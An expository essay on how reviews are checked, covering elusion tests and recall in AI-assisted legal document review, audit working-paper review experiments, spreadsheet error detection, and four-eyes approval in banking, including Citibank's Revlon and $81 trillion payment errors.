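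A review can miss a large share of the relevant documents and still have a low elusion rate. If the reviewers had found only 900 relevant documents, the same 1% would mean they had missed half.

The sample also has to come from everything the review set aside. In active learning, a common form of technology-assisted review, software keeps sending reviewers the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant and learns from each decision. The review stops when few relevant documents turn up. The documents set aside include some that nobody has read and some that a reviewer read and rejected. Many parties have tested only the unread ones.

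*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows the effect with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

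A party that samples only the unread pile and trusts its reviewers' decisions on the rest would report a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Real reviews can show gaps of similar size. ACEDS cites a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues in which the elusion-only method estimated recall at 91% and the fuller method estimated it at 55%. Courts in the Uber sexual assault and insulin pricing cases have refused to let a party rely on an elusion sample alone. The lawyer judging the samples should also not know which pile a document came from, because a lawyer who knows that a colleague rejected it may expect it to be irrelevant.

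### Contract reviewers whose mistakes passed the check

In 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP ran an experiment that shows how supervisors can overlook a contract team's errors. A 24-person team used active learning to review 45,004 public documents from opioid litigation. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on marketing drugs and controlled substances. The team's elusion test found nothing relevant among the unread documents, for a reported recall of 100%. An expert then judged 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions. Based on the expert's answers, the team had found 64% of the relevant documents.

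The figures in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis show where the losses occurred. The expert marked 73 documents in the sample as relevant, and the team had selected 47 of them. The software had not shown the reviewers two of the other 26. The reviewers had read the remaining 24 and rejected them, and those wrong rejections also became training data for the software. In *Gen AI TAR*, a critique of the study, Cameron concludes that a check has to cover the people and the software together.

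Some of the 24 may reflect a different reading of a difficult standard. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract reviewers had marked relevant, so if the reviewers' answers were treated as correct, the expert's recall would be only 39%. In a real case, however, that much disagreement would mean that the supervising lawyer had failed to get the team to apply his or her reading of the request, and the elusion test would not have revealed it.

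### Generative AI against human reviewers

The Redgrave experiment was mainly meant to compare that team with aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. A lawyer writes instructions and the tool labels every document. *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study, reports that the tool had higher recall than the team (88% against 64%) but lower precision (29% against 39%). The AI review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, and the human review took 1,123.

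Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. The AI figure counts everything the tool selected, whereas the human figure counts only documents that the software selected and a contract reviewer then approved. They recalculated recall for both tools with and without the contract reviewer's approval, still using the expert's answers.

| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI | Active learning |
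|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 88% | 97% |
| Contract reviewers, among documents the tool selected | 59.5% | 64% |

They conclude that generative AI was comparable to the older method, not better. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active-learning software had sent reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A party that relied on it alone would hand over three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of those documents would be relevant. Another older method, which learned from 2,000 decisions by the contract reviewers, is a stronger rival because it roughly matched the AI tool. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they have a stake in the result, just as Relativity does.

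The second row of the table matters most to a firm that plans to have people check an AI tool's selections. If these contract reviewers had made the final decision, they would have cut the tool's recall from 88% to 59.5% by rejecting relevant documents it had found. They would presumably have rejected many irrelevant ones too, so adding a human reviewer can reduce false positives and still make the production less complete.

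The expert's key was not perfect either. After the blind review, the expert re-examined 151 documents that they had rejected and the AI tool had selected, this time with the tool's reasons and citations. The expert changed ten of them to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. Counting those ten, the expert had originally found 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%. Cameron notes that nobody tested whether the tool's reasons could also lead the expert to reverse a correct decision. The study had no second expert, so it cannot show whether the changes were corrections or the expert was merely persuaded.

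Other recent comparisons are weaker evidence on whether AI outperforms people. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Relativity tool's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. It reports 89% recall and 85% precision, with mixed results when the tool had to label specific issues. If the human decisions are the answer key, such a test can show that the tool agrees with people but not that it outperforms them, because every disagreement counts as the tool's mistake.

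Vendors have published higher figures. Everlaw tested its own tool on four sets of documents that people had already reviewed. Pasternak's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, an article on the company's site, reports that the tool's recall was 36% better than that of first-level reviewers in the one set that allowed a direct comparison. Another vendor, Syllo, reported in 2025 that a law firm using its system on 100,000 documents had an estimated recall of 99.4% and precision of 95.56%, according to ChannelBiz's *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review*. The archivist's agreement with their own earlier decisions was far below Syllo's scores. Before relying on such a score, a buyer should ask who wrote the answer key and whether they had seen the tool's answers first.

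*Guardrails Before Greenlights* (Winston & Strawn, January 2026) noted that no American authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. A party that does so should therefore expect to defend its validation.

### Which checks work on an AI review

A firm can validate an AI review with the same sampling methods it uses for a human one. It can have an expert judge a random sample of the whole collection, or test samples of the selected and rejected documents separately. Both methods work because the collection is fixed before the review starts and every document is either selected or rejected, so the firm knows the total and can still sample the rejected documents. Williams contrasts this kind of closed set with a generated brief.

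The expert should judge the sample before seeing the tool's reasons. The firm needs a fresh sample after any change to the prompt, including when a lawyer has used the old sample to improve the instructions. The sample also has to contain enough relevant documents to estimate recall precisely. In the Redgrave experiment, a sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones, and the AI tool's recall was estimated at between 78% and 94%. If only 1% of the collection were relevant, the expert would have to read about 7,300 documents to get a range that narrow.

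In active learning, a supervisor can watch how often relevant documents are still turning up and decide whether to continue. This check does not carry over so well to the generative tool in the Redgrave experiment. The tool sorted documents into a few categories, which left only two workable cutoffs and, as Cormack and Grossman complain, no principled way to choose between them.

Before handing over documents, the firm can check a sample for privileged ones, but a large production could still contain dozens even if the sample has none. The firm would do better to read in full every document that involves a lawyer, and use the sample to look for privileged documents that this rule misses. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) notes that generative tools also write a detailed rationale for each document. That rationale can be wrong even when the label is correct.

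Cameron makes a similar point about the summaries, chronologies and privilege-log entries that the same software can write. The Redgrave experiment tested none of these. A chronology has no set of rejected facts to sample, so a firm cannot run an elusion test on it. The firm can list the key documents beforehand and check whether each one appears, but this only catches missing documents that someone already knew were important.

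## Reviewing a subordinate's file or draft

In a document review, a second lawyer can check most decisions by opening one document. An audit file or a legal draft is harder to check because its parts depend on each other. A total can be correct and still come from the wrong invoices, so the supervisor has to follow the preparer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. Researchers have measured how well auditors do this by planting errors, known as seeded errors, in a file.

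### How a file moves up the ranks

An audit file consists of working papers, in which the team records what it tested and what it concluded. Suppose a staff auditor must check whether a company left unpaid bills out of its year-end accounts. The auditor lists the company's January payments, looks up the invoice for each, and marks any payment for goods that arrived in December. If there are none, the auditor concludes that the accounts include all the bills and signs the working paper.

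According to *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review* (Ballou, 1996), a senior or manager usually does the first and most detailed review, and later reviewers read more generally. In this example, the senior might compare the listed amounts with the invoices and recalculate the total. The manager might ask whether the auditor should have looked at February's payments too, and the partner may never open this working paper.

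An audit reviewer who finds a problem writes a review note telling the preparer what is wrong or missing and what to do about it. The reviewer might ask, for example, why the preparer did not mark an invoice dated December 20. The preparer answers, corrects the paper or does more testing, and the reviewer then signs off. Reviewers don't normally repeat the whole test. *Perspectives about audit review notes* (Kindy and Udeh) lists the aims of review as evaluating the procedures and the documentation, forming an opinion, and training staff.

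Many review notes are about presentation. In Kindy and Udeh's survey of 56 American auditors, 62.5% remembered receiving notes about the reviewer's preferences and style, more than remembered any other type. Notes correcting errors such as formula mistakes were the least common. Review notes are a firm's best record of what its reviewers caught, but Ballou reports that firms destroyed them when the audit ended because of concerns about liability.

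Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, put reviewing at more than half of an audit manager's working time. *Coaching Today's Auditors*, a more recent experiment, cites a figure of up to 30% for audit supervisors.

A partner reviews an associate's draft in a similar way. The partner marks up the draft, the associate revises it, and they repeat this until the partner is satisfied. But a brief usually comes without anything like a working paper. It contains the results of the associate's research, but not the searches behind them or the cases the associate read and left out. The partner has to ask about these or redo some of the research.

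There is little evidence on how well this works in law firms. The experiments described below tested auditors, students and spreadsheet users. Their results give a partner good reason to doubt that one careful reading catches every error, but they do not show what share of errors reviewers catch in legal drafts.

### Which errors each rank catches

In a 1994 experiment, Ramsay found that audit managers were better than seniors at detecting conceptual errors in working papers, while seniors were better at detecting mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down, with seniors more accurate on conceptual errors and staff auditors more accurate on mechanical ones. They conclude that auditors look more for conceptual problems as they rise in rank.

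They also combined individual reviewers' results into pairs. A senior paired with a staff auditor did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. To see why, suppose a file contains equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors. Suppose also that a senior finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the conceptual ones, that a manager finds 30% of the mechanical errors and 60% of the conceptual ones, and that each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's.

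| Reviewers | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Two seniors | 84% | 51% | 67.5% |
| One senior and one manager | 72% | 72% | 72% |

A second senior who reviews the same file mostly finds mechanical errors that the first has already caught. A manager finds more of what the first senior missed, although managers are no better at finding errors overall.

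Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested seniors and managers inside and outside the industries they specialised in. Within their own industry, the two ranks again caught different errors. Outside it, they were ineffective at finding either type.

Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams with "nominal" teams, made by combining the findings of a senior and a manager who had each worked alone. Within their specialism, the nominal teams caught more mechanical errors than the real ones and about as many conceptual errors. This may be because managers pay less attention to the arithmetic when they know a senior has already checked it. Two reviewers may therefore catch more if each reads the file before seeing the other's comments.

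Reviewers rarely find more than 50% of seeded errors, even in highly simplified experiments, according to *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010). The paper also cites a rate of 75% from Owhoso and colleagues, for industry specialists looking for errors common in their industry, but elsewhere it cites the same experiment for a rate below 50% in more realistic conditions.

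These figures are compatible if the 75% applies only to specialists facing familiar errors and the lower figure covers a wider mix of reviewers and errors. That would fit the finding that auditors did badly outside their own industry, but Gold and colleagues do not break down the lower figure, so this is an inference. A firm should not plan on 75% for an ordinary review.

In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found that reviewers who looked for only one type of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. They had 35 managers and 39 seniors review a realistic set of working papers, with half assigned to each approach. Professional guidance had once recommended this kind of specialisation, with seniors looking only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones, which seems sensible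 if each rank is better at one type. Bamber and Ramsay later reported that the specialised reviewers were also slower on average. That result comes from the same number of managers and seniors, all at one firm, so it is probably a further analysis of the same experiment and not an independent confirmation.

It isn't obvious why specialising failed, but one possible reason is that reviewers often notice one type of error while looking for another. For example, a manager told to ignore totals would not trace an odd-looking conclusion to a wrong total. A firm can still benefit from the differences between ranks without telling anyone to ignore part of the file.

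Even writing review notes can make a review worse. Ballou asked reviewers with experience of the financial services industry to examine a paper in which a client had explained an unexpected change in an account. Reviewers told to write review notes were more likely to accept an innocent explanation when the accounts were actually wrong. Those given general guidance on how to evaluate such explanations were less likely to do so, and the two effects offset each other when reviewers had both. Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention that reviewers needed to think of other explanations.

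### The same problem in spreadsheets

Bankers and accountants also check each other's spreadsheets, and experiments on this have produced similar detection rates. *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) tested 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students on six small spreadsheets, each with up to two seeded errors. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but the participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants were better than the MBA students at finding accounting errors, but experienced spreadsheet users were no better than novices at finding formula errors.

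Changing how a spreadsheet was presented did not help reviewers much. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched a one-page spreadsheet for eight errors and found about half. Those who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers.

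Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The groups found no new errors when they met. They only pooled those their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

If every error were equally easy to find and the reviewers missed errors independently, all three would miss a given error about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and the group would find about 95% of errors rather than 83%. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than this calculation suggests. The pairs of auditors in the invented example above would probably fall short of their calculated rates for the same reason.

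*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports detection rates approaching 90% only for typing and pointing slips in short formulas. The rates are far lower for errors of logic, slips in long formulas, and omissions.

A seeded error may also be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used spreadsheets containing mistakes that students had made while building a projected income statement. People found these natural errors at rates comparable to those in the seeded-error experiments, which suggests that seeding did not greatly distort the figures for human reviewers, at least for spreadsheets.

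Checking software produced very different results. In an earlier study that Aurigemma and Panko describe, two spreadsheet-checking programs flagged at least 80% of the seeded errors. The two programs that Aurigemma and Panko tested were almost useless on the students' natural errors, even though the people scoring them gave them the benefit of the doubt. The two studies used different programs, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap, but a high score on seeded errors does not guarantee a useful check.

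Aurigemma and Panko also describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, who compared how well 65 people and 11 checking programs found 15 planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

| Seeded error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range | 57% | 9% |
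| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

People and software missed different errors, which is a reason to use both. The software followed fixed rules, so its failures are not evidence of how well today's AI systems check spreadsheets.

### What reviewers know about the preparer

Reviewers usually know who prepared a file, so they rarely judge it on its contents alone. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) examined two kinds of error: classification errors, which are wrong decisions about one item in a sample, and conclusion errors, which are wrong conclusions about the whole group of items. Reviewers who did not know the preparer redid more of the work than those who did, but did not find more classification errors. They also found fewer conclusion errors on complex tasks, while familiarity made no difference to conclusion errors found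 on routine tasks.

Caution about a stranger's work led reviewers to check more, but their results were no better. Perhaps reviewers who know the preparer know where that person tends to make mistakes and can spend their time there.

But knowing the preparer can also bias a reviewer. In Tan and Jamal's *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* (2001), managers rated memos by two seniors from their own teams, one the firm considered outstanding and one it considered average. They rated the memos first with the seniors' names on them and later without. Average managers gave the outstanding seniors higher marks only when they could see the names. Managers the firm considered outstanding did not show this bias.

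The order of the two ratings makes the result more convincing. The average managers had already given the outstanding seniors higher marks, and remembering those marks would tend to preserve the gap, yet the gap disappeared. *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* reports that reputation biased public accountants and other professionals to the same degree.

A preparer's personal opinions can influence the reviewer too. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned whether the preparer had found the client's controller, its head of accounting, pleasant or arrogant. Recommendations could differ widely depending on that opinion.

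Preparers also know their reviewers and tailor files to suit them, which researchers call stylization. An auditor whose manager cares about tidy documentation may put more effort into the paperwork than into testing the conclusion. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, found strong evidence that public-sector seniors and managers tailored the content and presentation of their papers. They were less aware of others tailoring papers for them.

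Expecting preparers to tailor their work can help a reviewer, but it doesn't always. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, varied whether the preparer had emphasised conclusions or documentation. Reviewers' habits of looking for certain errors sometimes helped and sometimes hindered their response, depending on their rank and how sensitive they were to tailoring.

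The preparer may tailor the file to the reviewer's view without meaning to. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence read individual items as more consistent with that view. If a file prepared this way agrees with the partner, the agreement is weak confirmation, because the partner's opinion helped produce it.

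Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that staff and senior auditors were overconfident when judging errors in working papers, with no difference by rank or type of error. Panko's students were also overconfident when they inspected spreadsheets alone. So a reviewer's sense of having read a file thoroughly is not good evidence that few errors remain.

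### Reading an AI draft without the usual clues

Supervisors can use several clues to decide which parts of a human draft to check closely. They may know that an associate is good at contract law and weak on procedure. The associate may admit to being unsure about one argument, or leave a gap in the draft. A clumsy section may show that the writer ran out of time or did not understand the point. The experiments above did not measure how much admissions of doubt or rough writing help reviewers, so it is uncertain how much worse reviews would be without those clues.

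An AI draft gives a reviewer few reliable signs of where it is wrong. Its prose is usually just as fluent where the analysis is wrong as where it is right. It may contain cautious phrases, but lawyers and accountants use these routinely, and an AI system can reproduce them in passages that are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. A firm can test this by checking passages with and without such phrases for errors. If 10% of the passages with them contain errors and 9% of the others do, the phrases are almost no help in deciding where to look.

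A track record is more useful, provided the firm keeps a separate one for each task and model version. A general impression that a tool is "good" is riskier. In Tan and Jamal's study, average managers rated the same memo more generously when they knew that a strong colleague had written it, and reviewers might do the same with a well-regarded AI tool. A firm could guard against this by hiding who or what prepared a draft during the first reading. But knowing the preparer can also help a reviewer, as it did on complex tasks in Asare and McDaniel's experiment.

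A reviewer can also look for errors by having the AI system do the same task several times and comparing the answers. Where the answers differ, at least one is probably wrong, so the reviewer can start checking there. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since the system may repeat the same mistake.

A reviewer can ask a human preparer how they arrived at a number in a working paper and judge the answer. The reviewer can ask an AI system the same question, but its explanation may be plausible and still not match how it got the number. Ballou's reviewers had trouble rejecting a plausible but wrong explanation from a client, and an AI system can produce one for every line. It is safer to ask for the source documents and the calculation and check the number against them.

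Instructions that reveal the preferred answer can also make the draft less informative. A partner who asks an AI system for a memo explaining why a contract is enforceable should expect a memo that reaches that conclusion. Wilks found that auditors, too, read evidence differently once they knew the partner's view. A partner who wants a second opinion should ask whether the contract is enforceable and leave out the preferred answer.

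Specialists will probably keep the part of their advantage that comes from knowing the subject. A banking specialist knows roughly how large a lender's reserve for bad loans should be, and will question an odd figure whoever produced it. The accountants in Galletta's 1993 experiment presumably found more accounting errors because they knew the subject.

Specialists also benefit from knowing which mistakes people in the industry usually make. The 75% detection rate applied to common industry errors, and an AI system may make uncommon ones. For example, a junior auditor might use last year's interest rate, while an AI system might take the right rate from the wrong company's report. A specialist who checks mainly for the usual mistakes could miss the AI system's error. A specialist should still be the better choice to review an AI draft, but the 75% rate may not apply. A test with seeded errors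 would need to include the kinds that the AI system makes.

The division of labour between ranks also matters when a firm decides who reviews AI output. If an AI system replaces the staff auditor and the senior, and its work goes straight to a manager, the firm loses the people who were best at finding mechanical errors. Software can recalculate totals and compare amounts with their sources, which may make up for much of this loss. But the firm has to set up those checks, because the manager is likely to concentrate on conceptual questions.

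Gold and colleagues cite research showing that auditors do better work when they expect someone to review it. A firm cannot assume that telling an AI system that its work will be reviewed has the same effect.

Human preparers sometimes notice their own mistakes later, for instance while tidying the file for storage. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors from German firms what they would do if they found an error after the review. They were more willing to report mechanical errors if the office treated mistakes as something to learn from, and more willing to report their own than a colleague's. Nobody has the same memory of preparing an AI system's draft, so the firm has to schedule any second look.

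Coaching the preparer may also improve the review. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors reviewed a colleague's search for unrecorded bills. Those whose comments did more to develop the preparer also found more planted errors. They took longer, so coaching may be a sign of a thorough reviewer. But the seniors also coached more when they expected to work with the preparer again the following year, because they expected to benefit from it. A reviewer who can't teach an AI system anything lasting has less reason to write the kind of explanatory comments that were associated with finding more errors. A firm could restore some of that incentive by letting reviewers change the instructions the system uses for the next file.

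Speed is a more immediate problem. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) advises limiting individual inspections to about an hour because people cannot stay vigilant for longer and reports that detection falls when inspectors work faster. An AI system can produce a full day's worth of drafts to review in a few minutes, and a reviewer who rushes to keep up will probably miss more errors.

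Over time, reviewers may also lose the experience of doing the work. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) studied what happens when audit firms send basic tasks to service centres. When reviewing similar work later, accounting students who had first prepared a test themselves found more mechanical errors than students who had only done reviews. Today's managers prepared many working papers before they began reviewing them. If AI systems take over that work, firms may still have to give trainees some of it so that they learn to recognise mistakes.

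## Requiring a second approver: the four-eyes rule

An approver in a bank usually either lets a transaction go ahead or stops it, whereas an audit manager who finds a problem in a file can send it back with questions. For a payment, the maker enters the recipient, account number and amount, and the payment system holds the entry in a queue. The checker logs in separately, compares the entry with the customer's instruction, and releases or rejects it. The system does not let makers release their own entries. In lending, the loan officer who deals with the customer proposes a credit rating or a loan, and a credit officer decides whether to accept it.

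The rule is meant to stop fraud and catch mistakes, and it can do one without the other. A clerk who wants to send the bank's money to a friend has to deceive the checker, recruit them or steal their password. Even a checker who catches only half of all false payments makes repeated theft dangerous, because a thief who tries five times has only about a 3% chance of getting away with all five.

The risk of getting caught does not deter honest mistakes, because the clerk doesn't know about them. The rule therefore stops only the mistakes that the checker catches.

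### What two reviewers miss together

If two reviewers miss errors independently of each other, the share that gets past both is:

share missed = (1 − first detection rate) × (1 − second detection rate)

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 60% of errors when working attentively.

| Arrangement | First reviewer catches | Second reviewer catches | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attentive reviewer | 60% | none | 40% |
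| Two attentive reviewers | 60% | 60% | 16% |
| Second reviewer trusts the first | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Each relies on the other | 35% | 35% | 42% |

In the last row, the bank pays two reviewers but catches less than one attentive reviewer would alone. This happens whenever both reviewers' detection rates fall below about 37%.

Reviewers who find the same errors hard to see do worse than the formula predicts, as Panko's groups of students did. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, and 20 of them are not visible on the approval screen. Each of two reviewers finds 60 of the other 80, which is still a detection rate of 60%. Together they miss 5 of the visible errors and all 20 of the hidden ones, or 25% of the total instead of the 16% the formula predicts. A third reviewer at the same screen would reduce this only to about 21%. To catch the hidden errors, someone has to look at different information,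 because checking the same screen more carefully would not reveal them.

### How much effort people put into a shared check

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested for it by having people cross-check an automated process while doing other work. Some checked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Those who shared it, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's.

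A 25% drop in each partner's detection rate is not enough to explain why the pair did no better than one person. If the partners had missed failures independently, the pair would still have done better unless people working alone caught about 89% or more. So either the task was easy for one person or the partners tended to miss the same failures.

The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. This is encouraging for banks, which already record who approved each payment and could tell checkers which errors they let through.

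Those partners worked at the same time, whereas a bank's checker comes after the maker. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested checks done one after the other. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, and one image in ten contained one. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than the roughly 64% that two independent solo inspectors would have found. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 for people working alone.

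In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw scripted marks presented as their partner's. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, then missed all nine targets in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9). In the last quarter they found 34% of the targets, against 36% for people working alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Pairs again did much better than individuals, finding 67%.

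So a second check can work well, even when the second person sees the first person's answer. But these participants had nothing else to do. Cymek also describes a 2022 study in which people did quality control alongside two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings put in substantially less effort, although the teams still caught more defects than individuals did.

The experiment closest to office work is a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, also described by Cymek, in which people checked a document for errors. The second person spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed the document, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

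A bank's checker usually works under the conditions that encouraged loafing. The checker sees the maker's entry, the maker is nearly always right, and other payments are waiting for approval. Errors are also much rarer than one in ten, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Field evidence doesn't settle how much this matters. Studies in industries where mistakes are dangerous have not shown that two-person checks find more errors than one-person checks. In breast cancer screening, some studies found a small gain from a second reader and others found none.

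### When the preparer expects a correction

Unlike a typist entering a payment, a loan officer may have reasons to want a particular answer. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The banks tied loan officers' pay, directly or indirectly, to how much they lent. Credit officers' pay was not tied to lending, so they had less reason to want a generous rating.

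All six banks used the same rating software. It calculated a rating from 1 to 8 using the client's accounts and the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as the quality of management. The loan officer could then override the result by giving a reason. About three-quarters of the ratings needed a credit officer's approval, which was required based on the loan officer's rank and how much the bank had at stake.

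Loan officers proposed ratings about a fifth of a notch higher on average when someone else had to approve them. Credit officers reversed about one in eight increases of one notch. They reversed about one in six overrides but hardly changed ratings that loan officers had raised through the seven questions. More experienced loan officers relied more on the questions and less on overrides, apparently because they had learned what the approvers checked.

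Brown and colleagues knew which clients later defaulted at two of the banks, so they could also check who was right. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, a one-notch upgrade by the loan officer was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower. Loan officers' adjustments predicted default about as well when a credit officer had to approve them, but the credit officers' corrections did not predict default.

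This is the best evidence here from real banking decisions, but it has limits. The banks did not assign approval at random, and only one bank had large numbers of ratings both with and without it. At that bank, the inflation was clear only when the researchers did not control for the loan officers' experience. The default analysis included only 161 defaults. Correcting a rating may also have changed the loan's terms, and therefore its chance of default. The study is about judgement, so it does not show how many wrong figures or missing documents the credit officers caught.

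A preparer who expects a correction may adjust the proposal in advance to offset it. A credit officer who lowers one rating in eight looks to supervisors like an active reviewer, but some of those reductions may only undo inflation that the review caused.

### Two people tempted by the same deal

Laboratory experiments on the four-eyes rule and dishonesty have mostly given two people the chance to cheat together. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten rounds. One player offered a bribe to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and deliver the favour. A completed deal paid both players but cost the public more than they gained. In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they still disagreed after exchanging messages, the honest option was applied.

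Despite this veto, corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one. The success rate was 25% with one official, 47% with two who faced the same individual incentives, and 42% with two who had to split the bribe. If each of two officials had independently agreed to 25% of the deals, only about 6% would have gone through. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out that cooperating with the briber would pay over several rounds.

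In a similar bribery game, requiring two people on the briber's side made no difference when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, gave 186 finance professionals and 222 students the chance to take money from 16 other participants. Each person decided once alone and once with a partner after an online chat. The professionals took 64.1% of the money alone and 66.6% in pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers ran the analysis in 960 ways, and none showed a significant effect of deciding in pairs.

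These experiments test honesty, while Cymek's experiments test whether people catch errors. The loan study falls between the two, since a generous rating can be an honest opinion or a way to win business. Neither honesty result shows that the rule fails against an ordinary thief, because in both games the second person shared the gains, whereas a bank's checker normally earns nothing from a false payment. The Innsbruck game also allowed participants to take the money, so it measured selfishness more than willingness to break a rule. Schikora's result is a warning about collusion, especially since the same two officials worked together for all ten rounds. A bank can reduce that risk by changing who checks whom.

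### Three errors that passed every reviewer

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), staff could process the transaction in the bank's software, Flexcube, only by entering it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then directing the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. The law firm Cadwalader explains that Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode this default.

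Three people handled the transaction under what Citibank called a six-eye procedure. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver did a final review, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. The screen showed an internal account next to the word "principal", which looked right. But the software needed the same instruction in two other fields, and all three believed that one field was enough, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

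Citibank wired about $894 million of its own money to the lenders. It noticed the next day and got back about $385 million, according to a case summary by Midpage. The trial court let the other lenders keep the rest, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

The three reviewers shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third looked at the same screen as the first and drew the same conclusion. They were not necessarily careless, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Seeing the total about to leave the bank would have revealed the error to anyone who knew the interest was $7.8 million.

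Citigroup's second error was much easier to see. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official who had to check the transaction before processing both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The Financial Times reported that staff had used a rarely needed backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete.

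That explains how the wrong number was entered, but not why the second official approved it. Anyone who read the amount would have questioned a sum nearly three times the annual output of the United States. The official most likely approved the entry without reading the amount, perhaps because they had checked many similar payments that were fine.

Fortune (2025) reports that a third employee noticed a problem with Citigroup's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the payment posted. That employee was looking at the payment's effect on the accounts, not at the payment form. The credit was reversed several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup called it a "near miss", one of ten involving $1 billion or more that year, according to internal figures cited by Quartz.

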